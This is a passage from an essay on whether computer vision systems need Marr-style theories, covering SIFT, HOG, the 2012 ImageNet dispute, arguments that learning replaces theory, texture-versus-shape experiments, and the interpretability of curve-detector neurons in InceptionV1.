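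In the last step, SIFT divides the point's surroundings into a 4 × 4 grid of squares and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 128 numbers. An edge can move a little within its square without changing these numbers much, which helps when the viewpoint changes. Lowe took the idea from Edelman, Intrator and Poggio's model of cells in the visual cortex. In their tests on objects rotated by 20 degrees, allowing for such shifts raised recognition accuracy from 35% to 94%.

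SIFT also compensates for lighting. Making every pixel brighter by the same amount leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. Higher contrast multiplies all the differences by the same factor, so SIFT rescales each list of 128 numbers so that their squares add up to one. With only two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) would both become (0.6, 0.8).

These are the kind of reasons Marr wanted. Each starts from something that varies between two views of the same surface, and leads to a measurement unaffected by it. But Lowe chose the specific settings by experiment. He distorted 32 photographs in known ways and measured how often SIFT found the same points again. It did so most often when it sampled three scales for every doubling in size. The 4 × 4 grid with eight directions did best in a hard test with surfaces tilted by 50 degrees, and finer descriptions could do worse. Lowe also capped each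 of the 128 numbers, because lighting on a solid object tends to alter the strength of edges more than their direction, and he chose the cap of 0.2 by experiment.

Marr's standard also requires a proof that the measurements are enough to pick out the correct match, but Lowe relied on a test instead. SIFT rejects a match if the closest description in its database is more than 0.8 times as far away as the next closest one. With a database of 40,000 points, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and fewer than 5% of the correct ones. The result shows that small patches of the world are distinctive enough to match, but it does not explain why.

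SIFT therefore provides a good partial theory of how to find the same thing again, but no theory of what makes something a member of a category. It can find a particular toy train in a cluttered picture but cannot recognise trains in general. Lowe's suggestions for further research included learning features suited to particular categories of object.

### Pedestrians and parts

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG, in 2005 to find people in photographs. Like SIFT, HOG records edge directions in small squares, but its squares cover a whole person-sized window. It adjusts the contrast of each square relative to its neighbours. A trained classifier then weighs all the measurements to determine whether the window contains a person.

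Dalal and Triggs compared many versions of each step by how many people the detector missed at a fixed rate of false alarms. The detector did best with no blurring before it measured the edges. This result is at odds with Marr's argument for blurring, although Marr wanted to locate edges at several scales and HOG only has to detect people. The detector also did better when it ignored whether an edge went from dark to light or from light to dark. Dalal and Triggs suggested that people's clothes and backgrounds vary too much for this information to help, and noted that it does help with cars and motorbikes. Their explanation is based on facts about the world, but they offered it after they had measured the detector's performance.

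Deformable part models, which Felzenszwalb, Girshick, McAllester and Ramanan described in 2010, added an idea about objects. An object consists of parts that can move a little relative to one another. The model has one HOG filter for the whole object and several finer ones for parts, and it scores a possible location as follows:

score = whole-object match + Σ (part match − displacement penalty) + constant

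If a wheel filter has a match of 0.9 slightly away from the wheel's usual position, where the penalty is 0.2, the wheel adds 0.7 to the score. The training images had boxes around whole objects only, so the model had to learn where the parts were as well as what they looked like. The designers assumed that objects have movable parts, and the model learned from the data what the parts of a bicycle are. Earlier part models had often scored below simpler templates on difficult datasets, and the designers also aimed to close that gap. According to *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), the designers' models were the best on PASCAL, the main object-detection benchmark before ImageNet, until deep networks overtook them.

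Hand-designed features also resembled learned networks in structure. LeCun (2010) broke SIFT and HOG down into filters for oriented edges, a step that selects the strongest response, and a histogram that adds up the results. Layers of a trained vision network can have the same general form, but training determines the filters. Marr might have shared part of LeCun's objection to hand-designed features. In a lecture on recognition, LeCun said the goal was to recognise objects from their shape, and complained that texture and distinctive local features merely "sweep the real problems under the rug".

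### The dispute of 2012

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) added a prologue about resistance to neural networks to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". They wrote that most vision researchers believed people had to design such a system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task.

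The conference was CVPR, and the paper was almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, by Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012). Their system labels every pixel in a photograph with the kind of object it belongs to. A trained network computes features around each pixel, while a separate procedure divides the image into a tree of larger and smaller regions. The system then chooses regions that each seem to contain only one kind of object. Other designers could use the reasoning behind this last rule, whatever they think of the learned features.

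LeCun's account differs slightly. In a letter to the conference's organisers that circulated online in 2012, he withdrew the paper after poor reviews and said he would send it to a machine-learning conference. He had expected good reviews because the system beat published results on three standard datasets, was much faster than its competitors and learned all its features. He was astonished that reviewers had counted the learning against it. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. In another set of slides, LeCun (2013) marked an earlier paper on feature learning as "rejected by every conference, 2008-2009".

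Both accounts come from longtime advocates of neural networks, not from reviewers. They are good evidence that some reviewers disliked learned features, but weaker evidence that vision researchers in general wanted a theory. Some researchers doubted neural networks for a simpler reason, which was their poor record. Pascal Fua, a vision researcher at EPFL, told CVPR Daily (2020) that when he started his PhD, people told him neural networks did not work and he should not touch them. Yuille and Liu likewise describe the performance of the first two waves of neural network research as mostly disappointing. A reviewer who remembered that history could reject a network without holding any view about levels of explanation.

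*Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes the idea that the field had largely abandoned convolutional networks, which apply the same learned filters at every position in an image. It points out that a group of these networks won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with half the error rate of humans. In August of that year, about 90 researchers met at a workshop to help set a direction for the field, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers Push Towards New Frontiers in Computer Vision*. Yuille, who organised the workshop with Aude Oliva, later recalled "enormous disagreement" there about the potential of deep networks.

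Deep networks showed their practical value on a larger benchmark in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Systems had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used summaries of hand-designed features. One of their networks alone had an error rate of 18.2%. The three researchers recall that vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two. The speed of this switch suggests that the sceptics had cared about performance at least as much as insight.

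### The ImageNet network by the same standard

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also gave reasons based on facts about the world. They justified using a convolutional network by assuming that the same kinds of pattern occur in all parts of an image and that pixels depend mainly on their neighbours. They called these assumptions "strong and mostly correct". They added mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs to the training data. They recoloured the photographs because an object's identity doesn't change when the colour or intensity of the light does. Lowe had used a similar fact to design SIFT's treatment of lighting. Recolouring alone reduced the error rate of the network's first guesses by more than one percentage point.

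Many other choices depended on scores, as they had for Lowe. Krizhevsky and his colleagues chose four constants in one step of the network by testing values on a separate set of images. They justified the network's depth by noting that it did worse when they removed layers.

Lowe could explain why SIFT measures edge directions, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues' network learned its filters, so they could only look at the 96 in the first layer after training and report that these responded to edges of various orientations and to coloured blobs. First-layer filters are easy to interpret because they act directly on the image. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and the paper has no comparable description of what their filters detect.

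### Accepting the results and keeping the objection

Six years after the contest, Yuille and Liu accepted that deep networks almost always outperformed the alternatives, and said they spent half their time defending the networks against critics. But they argued that if vision science aims to discover underlying principles, explaining something with an uninterpretable network "would not be very satisfying", though they acknowledged that reasonable people can disagree about this. They also argued that, in engineering, people need interpretable models to fix errors and to guarantee performance and safety.

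Vision researchers gave examples of failures that a good average score can hide. In one test, a network had to detect a sofa in computer-generated scenes. With the camera on one side of the sofa and raised by 30 degrees, the detection score was a perfect 1.0. At 60 degrees on the same side, it fell to 0.1. In another test, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in a jungle. The network labelled the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird, presumably because people hold guitars more often than monkeys do and jungles contain more birds than guitars.

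Yuille and Liu thought larger datasets would not be enough to fix such problems. They expected the solution to involve models that build objects from parts according to explicit rules, somewhat as deformable part models had done. A simple graphics program might draw a single object using 13 settings for things like camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ possible images, and scenes with several objects have far more. No network can memorise every case, but that doesn't mean it needs to, because a network that learns how lighting affects one object may be able to apply this to others.

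Some of Yuille and Liu's other criticisms are now out of date. In 2018 most vision networks performed a single task, while general-purpose models now handle many. They also reported that vision researchers were reluctant to rely on synthetic images until these became more realistic, but FoundationStereo, the 2025 stereo system, was trained mainly on such images. The objection about understanding does not depend on these limitations, and better performance alone does not answer it.

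Fua's response was more practical. He called 2012 a "tsunami" that seemed to make classical vision researchers obsolete, but he thought they had adapted. His group later built older results about two-view geometry into deep networks. A theory of part of the task was still useful in these networks, even though they learned the rest through training.

### Four separate demands

In these documents, vision researchers make at least four demands that are easy to confuse because all of them can be called "insight". The table compares how fully SIFT and the 2012 ImageNet network meet each one.

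| Demand | SIFT | 2012 ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| A theory of the task | Partial: explains what should stay the same between two views | Weaker: general assumptions about images, but no account of what distinguishes the categories |
| A reason for each component | Reasons for most steps, with settings chosen by experiment | Reasons for parts of the design, but not for individual learned filters |
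| Prediction of failure | Measured limits for changes of viewpoint | An average error rate, with little guidance about which new images will fail |
| Lessons for the next system | Reusable measurements and methods | A reusable design, training method and set of learned features |

Of the demands made of learned systems, the demand for a theory is the closest to Marr's, and it outlived the 2012 dispute. At an MIT panel recorded in CBMM's *The Road to Intelligence*, the moderator asked whether understanding intelligence requires a theory, or whether it is enough for "some hackers" to get deep networks working without knowing why. Asking for a reason for each component is a smaller demand than asking for a theory. Dalal and Triggs could explain why HOG ignores the direction of contrast without having a theory of what people look like.

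Tests alone may be enough to predict when a vision system will fail. Lowe reported, largely from tests, that SIFT could reliably recognise flat, textured surfaces after rotations of up to about 50 degrees, but solid objects only up to about 30. Yuille and Liu describe a similar approach for learned stereo systems. Researchers already knew that shiny surfaces and areas without texture cause errors, so they used computer graphics to vary these factors one at a time and see which systems handled them well. This method depends on knowing what to vary. Yuille and Liu thought it would be very hard to find a short list of such factors for most visual tasks, though a theory of the task could help to supply one.

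The complaint about "no insight into how to design a vision system" is most naturally read as asking for lessons that carry over, and the critics were wrong to think there were none. Researchers soon found that they could adapt a network trained on ImageNet to detect objects in PASCAL, a dataset too small to train a deep network from scratch. This taught them something valuable about designing vision systems, even though they could not say how the network told a leopard from a cheetah.

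Such lessons can still be hard to pass on. In a later exchange about machine learning in general, Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the main problem was teaching, not a lack of theory. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers explain their insights to one another, because the field's methods looked like magic to newcomers.

Examining a trained network can also produce a lesson of this kind. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show which patterns in an image activate a given feature, and applied it to a network like the one that had won the ImageNet contest. They saw that the first layer mostly picked up very fine and very coarse detail, with little in between, and that moving its filters four pixels at a time caused distortions in the next layer. Without a theory of how to recognise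 objects, they corrected these faults by reducing the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and the steps from four pixels to two, and the network became more accurate.

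## The case that training removes the need for a theory of the task

Some researchers argue that nobody needs a theory of a task that a network can learn, or that for many tasks no such theory exists. Marr (1977) conceded part of this much earlier in *Artificial Intelligence*, where he divided problems by the kind of theory they allow.

### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

A problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can state what a system should compute and why, separately from any algorithm. The Fourier transform is Marr's example. A problem has a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it by acting at the same time, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr saw these as the two ends of a spectrum. Type 1 theories are often possible because physical influences tend to act independently of each other, as electrical forces and gravity normally do. When several influences matter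 about equally at the same time, a theory can't treat them one by one.

Marr's main candidate for a Type 2 theory was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. Many influences act on the chain as it moves, but only a few are decisive at any moment. A simplified theory has to leave some influences out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising studies in 1977 modelled the chain in detail and ran the simulation until the shape settled.

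Marr added that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. He also warned that a large program can "bury crucial decisions" under the many minor ones any program requires. Those decisions might have shown how to break the problem down properly, so a working program can obscure the theory behind it.

But Marr thought it was also a mistake to insist on a clean theory. Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics differ. He then found textures that differ in these statistics but still look alike. Marr preferred his own, messier account, in which many separate processes group the marks in an image. He suspected that English grammar might also have only a Type 2 theory.

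Marr judged Type 2 theories mainly by performance, because such a theory's "only possible virtue might be that it works". He complained that most AI programs of his time had little theory and also performed poorly, but today's trained networks perform well.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments can determine them. It learned from known structures and did not simulate how the protein chain moves as it folds. As Marr would have expected, its designers did not need a short theory of folding, but this doesn't prove that no such theory exists. They also gave the network the sequences of related proteins, because they knew that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over the course of evolution. A network that predicts the final shape does not explain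 how the chain gets there, which was the process Marr had described.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that such knowledge helps at first but that progress then levels off. Methods based on search and learning overtake those built on human knowledge because they keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, a program that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

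Sutton's examples of wasted effort in vision are edges, generalized cylinders and SIFT features, all of which he says the field has discarded. A generalized cylinder is the solid that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along an axis. For example, a circle that shrinks steadily as it moves sweeps out a cone. Marr based his description of objects as hierarchies of sticks on this idea. In 1977 he listed generalized cylinders among the Type 1 results in vision, meaning those with a clean theory.

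Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries and build in only the methods that can discover such things. This is close to saying that the interesting problems are Type 2 in Marr's sense.

The history is good evidence about performance, although Sutton overstates it for vision. He notes that modern networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about space and symmetry. Recent stereo systems also still use the geometry of two views.

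The history is much weaker evidence that what a network learns has no simple description. The network that learned modular addition found a fairly short method that nobody had given it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses this kind of case as "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time. Modular addition already has a simple theory, so such results don't show that a network trained on photographs also finds a simple method. But they do show that people can leave a task entirely to training and still get a solution they can describe.

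### A short recipe and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and they argue that nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They conclude that the description people can understand is the network's architecture, training objective and learning rule.

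They illustrate the difference with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. A player can learn any number of good rules for Go and still improve a lot by learning more. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader.

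Lillicrap and Kording expect short models to work only where the world is simple. One of their examples is the reflex that moves the eyes to compensate for head movements. Everyday objects are more complicated. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, and people know many facts about each of thousands of kinds of object.

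The training recipe is also more useful than the weights for building other systems. The weights are enough to perform the original task, but someone who knows the recipe can change it and train a network for a different one.

This argument sets a high standard for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording say that a useful description of a trained network would let programmers write an equally good network without training it. By that standard, nobody could understand a telephone directory without knowing all the numbers, although the method for looking up a number is short. A network might likewise store a huge number of facts about balloons and other objects but use them in ways that people can describe. Lillicrap and Kording also wrote that methods for examining trained networks were far from giving practitioners enough understanding to improve performance, but Zeiler and Fergus's changes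 to their first layer are at least one exception.

### Interpolation in place of rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that a network can work without a theory of its task because it has been trained on enough examples to fill in the gaps between them. They distinguish interpolation, which means predicting new cases within the range of past ones, from extrapolation, which means predicting cases outside it, and only extrapolation requires the rule that produced the data.

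They demonstrate the difference with a sine wave. Their network has one input, three layers of 300 neurons and one output, with about 180,600 weights in total. They trained it on 10,000 noisy points from the wave, all with *x* between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as good as those of the sine formula inside the training range but poor outside it.

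Hasson and colleagues then invented a world in which the curve follows a sine wave only between −5 and 5 and varies at random outside that interval. They retrained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it accurately predicted new points throughout. A scientist who had found the sine formula in the middle of the range would have made badly wrong predictions at the edges. Hasson and colleagues think that much of the real world also has no single simple rule, and that brains also learn by interpolation.

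Hasson and colleagues' larger example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It was trained on 200 million images of 8 million people and could then recognise people outside that set. They say the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones.

On this view, neural networks succeed largely because the world has regularities they can learn. One experiment cited in support trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled labels. The network memorised almost all of them but could not label new photographs. When the same network was trained on the same photographs with the correct labels, it also did well on new ones. So to generalise, a network needs regularities in the world, as well as dense sampling, enough capacity, a suitable objective and some way to avoid fitting noise.

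Marr also thought that vision is possible only because the world has regularities. He tried to identify the ones that stereo vision depends on, whereas Hasson and colleagues need only claim that some exist. Their claim explains why training can work but leaves failures hard to predict. In the sine-wave example, 7 is clearly outside the range from −5 to 5. It is much harder to tell whether a new photograph lies outside the range of a million others without a theory of which differences matter for the task.

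### Moving the levels to the learning process

Another way to do without a theory of the task is to keep Marr's levels but apply them to how a system learns. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) does this for the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images.

At the computational level, they say, the program's goal is to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Mathematicians express this goal with the Bellman equation. If chance plays no role, the equation is:

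*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an action earns 1 point now, the best next action has a value of 5, and *γ* is 0.9, the first action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

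Q-learning is at the algorithmic level. It repeatedly adjusts estimated values to fit this equation better. The neural network that stores the estimates is at the implementational level. Hamrick and Mohamed then apply the levels again to the part of the network that processes images.

| Level | The whole program | Its vision network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Choose the actions that earn the most reward | Turn images into a compact description that stays the same when things shift position |
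| Algorithmic | Q-learning | A convolutional network |
| Implementational | The network's design, the optimiser and a store of past experience | Efficient convolution on computer chips |

This helps to clarify arguments about the program. Critics complained that it did not really know what a ball or a paddle was. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this complaint could mean either that the program had the wrong goal, since the goal did not include finding objects, or that its network was unsuited to representing them.

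However, neither column describes how the trained program finds the ball. "Q-learning" describes how the network's weights changed during training, and "a convolutional network" describes a large family of possible procedures. The paper says that other classifications are possible and welcomes disagreement. Its method would also allow a third column for the procedure this particular network learned.

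Poggio made a related proposal in 2012, which put learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. He argued that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which algorithms or constraints the machine ends up using. Practical successes, such as vision systems for cars, suggested to him that this can work even for difficult problems, though he added that saying so is often an oversimplification. He also thought that full understanding still requires all the levels. (He also wrote that deep networks were "likely to be just a distraction", a few months before one won the ImageNet contest.)

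Poggio's own theory of learning depends on a claim about the task. He estimated that a single object can produce about 100 million distinguishable images, by multiplying 1,000 positions, 1,000 rotations in depth, 10 rotations in the image plane, and 10 sizes. But he doubted that people can distinguish more than 1,000 types of dog. Most of the variety in images would then come from viewpoint, so a system that first learns to ignore viewpoint should need far fewer examples afterwards. This reason for learning one thing before another is based on facts about images, and it is the kind of reason Marr wanted at the computational level.

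Two colleagues objected to the new levels in remarks that Poggio printed at the end of the paper. Joel Leibo did not see how anyone could give a complete description of a system at the level of learning. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on object shape, suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, alongside those of vision. Nishihara's suggestion fits the deep Q-network better, because the Bellman equation and Q-learning explain the learning process, but the trained network still needs its own explanation.

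A training objective also specifies less than a computational theory does. Marr remarked that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the problem of achieving it. The same is true of a training objective such as "label these photographs correctly."

### Texture, shape and similar scores

If a network's training objective and score determined what it computes, two networks that matched on both would also respond alike to unusual images. Experiments on texture and shape test this prediction.

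In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time.

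The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what an object was. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. So the same architecture, trained to assign the same labels, can learn to use different information. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the network trained on repainted pictures was right 60% of the time, compared with 76% for the standard one.

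Geirhos and colleagues also used networks that could combine evidence from small patches of an image but could not use the patches' arrangement. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the correct label was among such a network's five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. On the repainted pictures, this fell to 10%. A network can therefore make substantial progress towards the ImageNet objective without using overall shape.

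In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) later challenged the conclusion about texture. They point out that the "textures" in the mixed pictures also contained colours and bits of shape, and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

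Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, or cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid mainly destroys overall shape, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also destroys the shapes of parts. The table gives some of their results for 20 people and for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with a basic recipe and one with a modern recipe.

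| | People | Basic ResNet-50 | Modern ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pictures | 96.9% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| Share kept without texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Share kept after 3 × 3 shuffle | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Share kept after 6 × 6 shuffle | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |

The basic network relied most on the shapes of parts, and much less on texture than the 2018 experiment had suggested. Its comparison with the modern network, which has the same architecture and size, matters more here. Their accuracy on the original pictures differs by about two percentage points, but when the parts were scrambled, the modern network kept more than twice as much of its accuracy. The two networks therefore compute clearly different functions, and their accuracy on the original pictures barely reflects this.

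The comparison has weaknesses. A ResNet-50 had already classified most of the original pictures with high confidence, so they were easy. The modern recipe altered the training images differently, and some of its alterations may resemble shuffling. Hasson and colleagues could reply that scrambled photographs lie outside the range of the training data, where they would expect trouble. Lillicrap and Kording could add that the recipes were different. But then a useful account of the recipe must include the data and every detail of training, and they themselves say that nobody can convey the data in any straightforward way. Even someone who knew the whole recipe would have had to run the test to find out what each network relied on.

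### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law behind it. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

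*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the distance *r* between them. *G* is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

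They then trained the network a little further on some examples of the forces on planets and tested its predictions of other forces. If it already used something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted the predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all of them wrong and three of them without the distance. When they replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

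Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas may be weak evidence for this, because they all came from one network's predictions, and a search for short formulas can return almost anything when none fits. The result does show that the network did not readily adapt to Newton's law.

The task also may not have required that law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, and the researchers calculated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that had learned only about ellipses could therefore have predicted every orbit perfectly.

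The same researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. These networks almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. The training objective had rewarded them for knowing which moves were legal, and they had learned roughly that much about the board. (Other researchers have reported that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics.)

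In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network no information about which bins were adjacent. The network had learned only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

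They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well. The training objective and the simulated orbits were the same in both cases. Finding this information in the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it, but the results suggest that the network with 100 positions worked more like Kepler, using the ellipse, while the one with two worked more like Newton, using the force.

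The Keplerian network, which was given 100 positions, also predicted more accurately, so an engineer who went by the score would have chosen it. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because, under Newton's law, a planet's next position after a short interval depends only on its current position and the one before. They needed to know something about the task to get a network that represented the force so precisely, and they had to know what force was before they could look for it in the network.

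## The case that reverse engineering a network yields understanding

Unlike Liu and colleagues, who knew which law to look for, the founders of mechanistic interpretability proposed to start with a network's parts and build an understanding of the whole from them. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI, compared the idea to the discovery of cells, which microscopes made possible and which led to a new branch of biology.

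The article modelled its three main claims on ones that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. It claimed that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The evidence for the last claim, known as universality, was anecdotal. For example, the team had seen curve detectors in four well-known vision networks. They called all three claims speculative and noted that Schwann's third claim had turned out to be badly wrong.

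Claims about a single circuit are easy to test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they change its weights. But each circuit is a tiny part of a network. The team hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Marr's comparison with feathers challenges this hope, since a complete description of every feather would still leave out the aerodynamics. The team were optimistic because they had expected the weights to be a mess but found algorithms they could read.

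### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Their most thorough example comes from InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers designed in 2014 to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. Although the network was not explicitly trained to detect curves, an early layer called 3b contains a family of ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover nearly the full range of orientations.

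Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, focused on one of the ten, neuron 379. They first had a program adjust an image step by step until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they set the program to favor different kinds of image.

Photographs were harder to interpret. Many of those that excited the neuron most contained clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. The researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to the response, and found that the contributions came from the curves in the pictures. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. The neuron's strongest responses were to pictures he had labelled as curves, and its most negative values were for curves facing another way.

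Finally, the researchers drew their own curves. Some of these simple drawings raised the neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners.

The evidence is strong for large responses but less clear for small ones. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and clear curves are rare in photographs. After weighting each response by its size, the researchers estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires, and later found a faint curve in many of the pictures labelled as having none. The neuron is also fragile, since a barely visible change to a drawn curve can shift its response by several standard deviations.

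### Wiring a curve detector by hand

The neurons in 3b get most of their input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. Each early detector connects to each later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position. When both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve. At each point along that curve, an early detector that matches the local piece adds to the later detector's input, while one tuned to the opposite orientation subtracts from it.

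In a simplified example, an arc crosses three positions, and at each one the neuron has a weight of 1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one. If the right arc is present, each matching detector might give 2, for a total of 6. If the arc faces the other way, the opposite detectors give 2 each, the total is −6, and the neuron outputs zero. A piece of the right arc that covers only one position gives a total of 2. A neuron that prefers another orientation has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

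In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building a small network from its core ideas and setting every weight by hand. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, over a range of radii and orientations. The test is demanding because a network built on a misreading of the mechanism would probably have behaved differently. Lillicrap and Kording's standard for understanding a whole network was a description good enough to write the network without training it, and this result comes close to that for one small part. However, the match was only approximate, and the original neurons have many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand. The work on the curve family also took months, when the team had expected it to take a week.

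### A derived theory of edges and a discovered circuit for curves

Marr and Hildreth began with what an edge detector must handle, such as brightness changes at many scales, and derived a filter from that. The curve researchers instead began with trained filters and worked out what they respond to and how. They explained why this arrangement of weights detects curves, but said much less about why a network that classifies objects should detect curves.

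Part of the answer is that neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, so curves are useful to the rest of the network. A computational theory would also need a fact about the world. For instance, smooth objects usually have smoothly curving outlines, so a curve in an image is evidence of where an object ends and what shape it is. That argument comes from thinking about objects and images, and nobody could derive it from the weights alone. Ideally, the theory would also explain why ten neurons and a radius of 60 pixels suit the task.

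Without a theory of what a curve detector ought to compute, it is hard to tell whether some of its behaviour is useful or a flaw. For example, curve detectors in many networks respond a little more when short lines meet the curve at right angles, an effect that *Curve Detectors* calls "combing". Combing may help to detect fur, or common objects such as wheels with spokes and clocks with markings around the rim. It may mark a strong contrast between the curve and its surroundings, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit. The researchers did not favour any of these explanations. Marr, by contrast, could call a stray edge fragment an error because his theory defined an edge.

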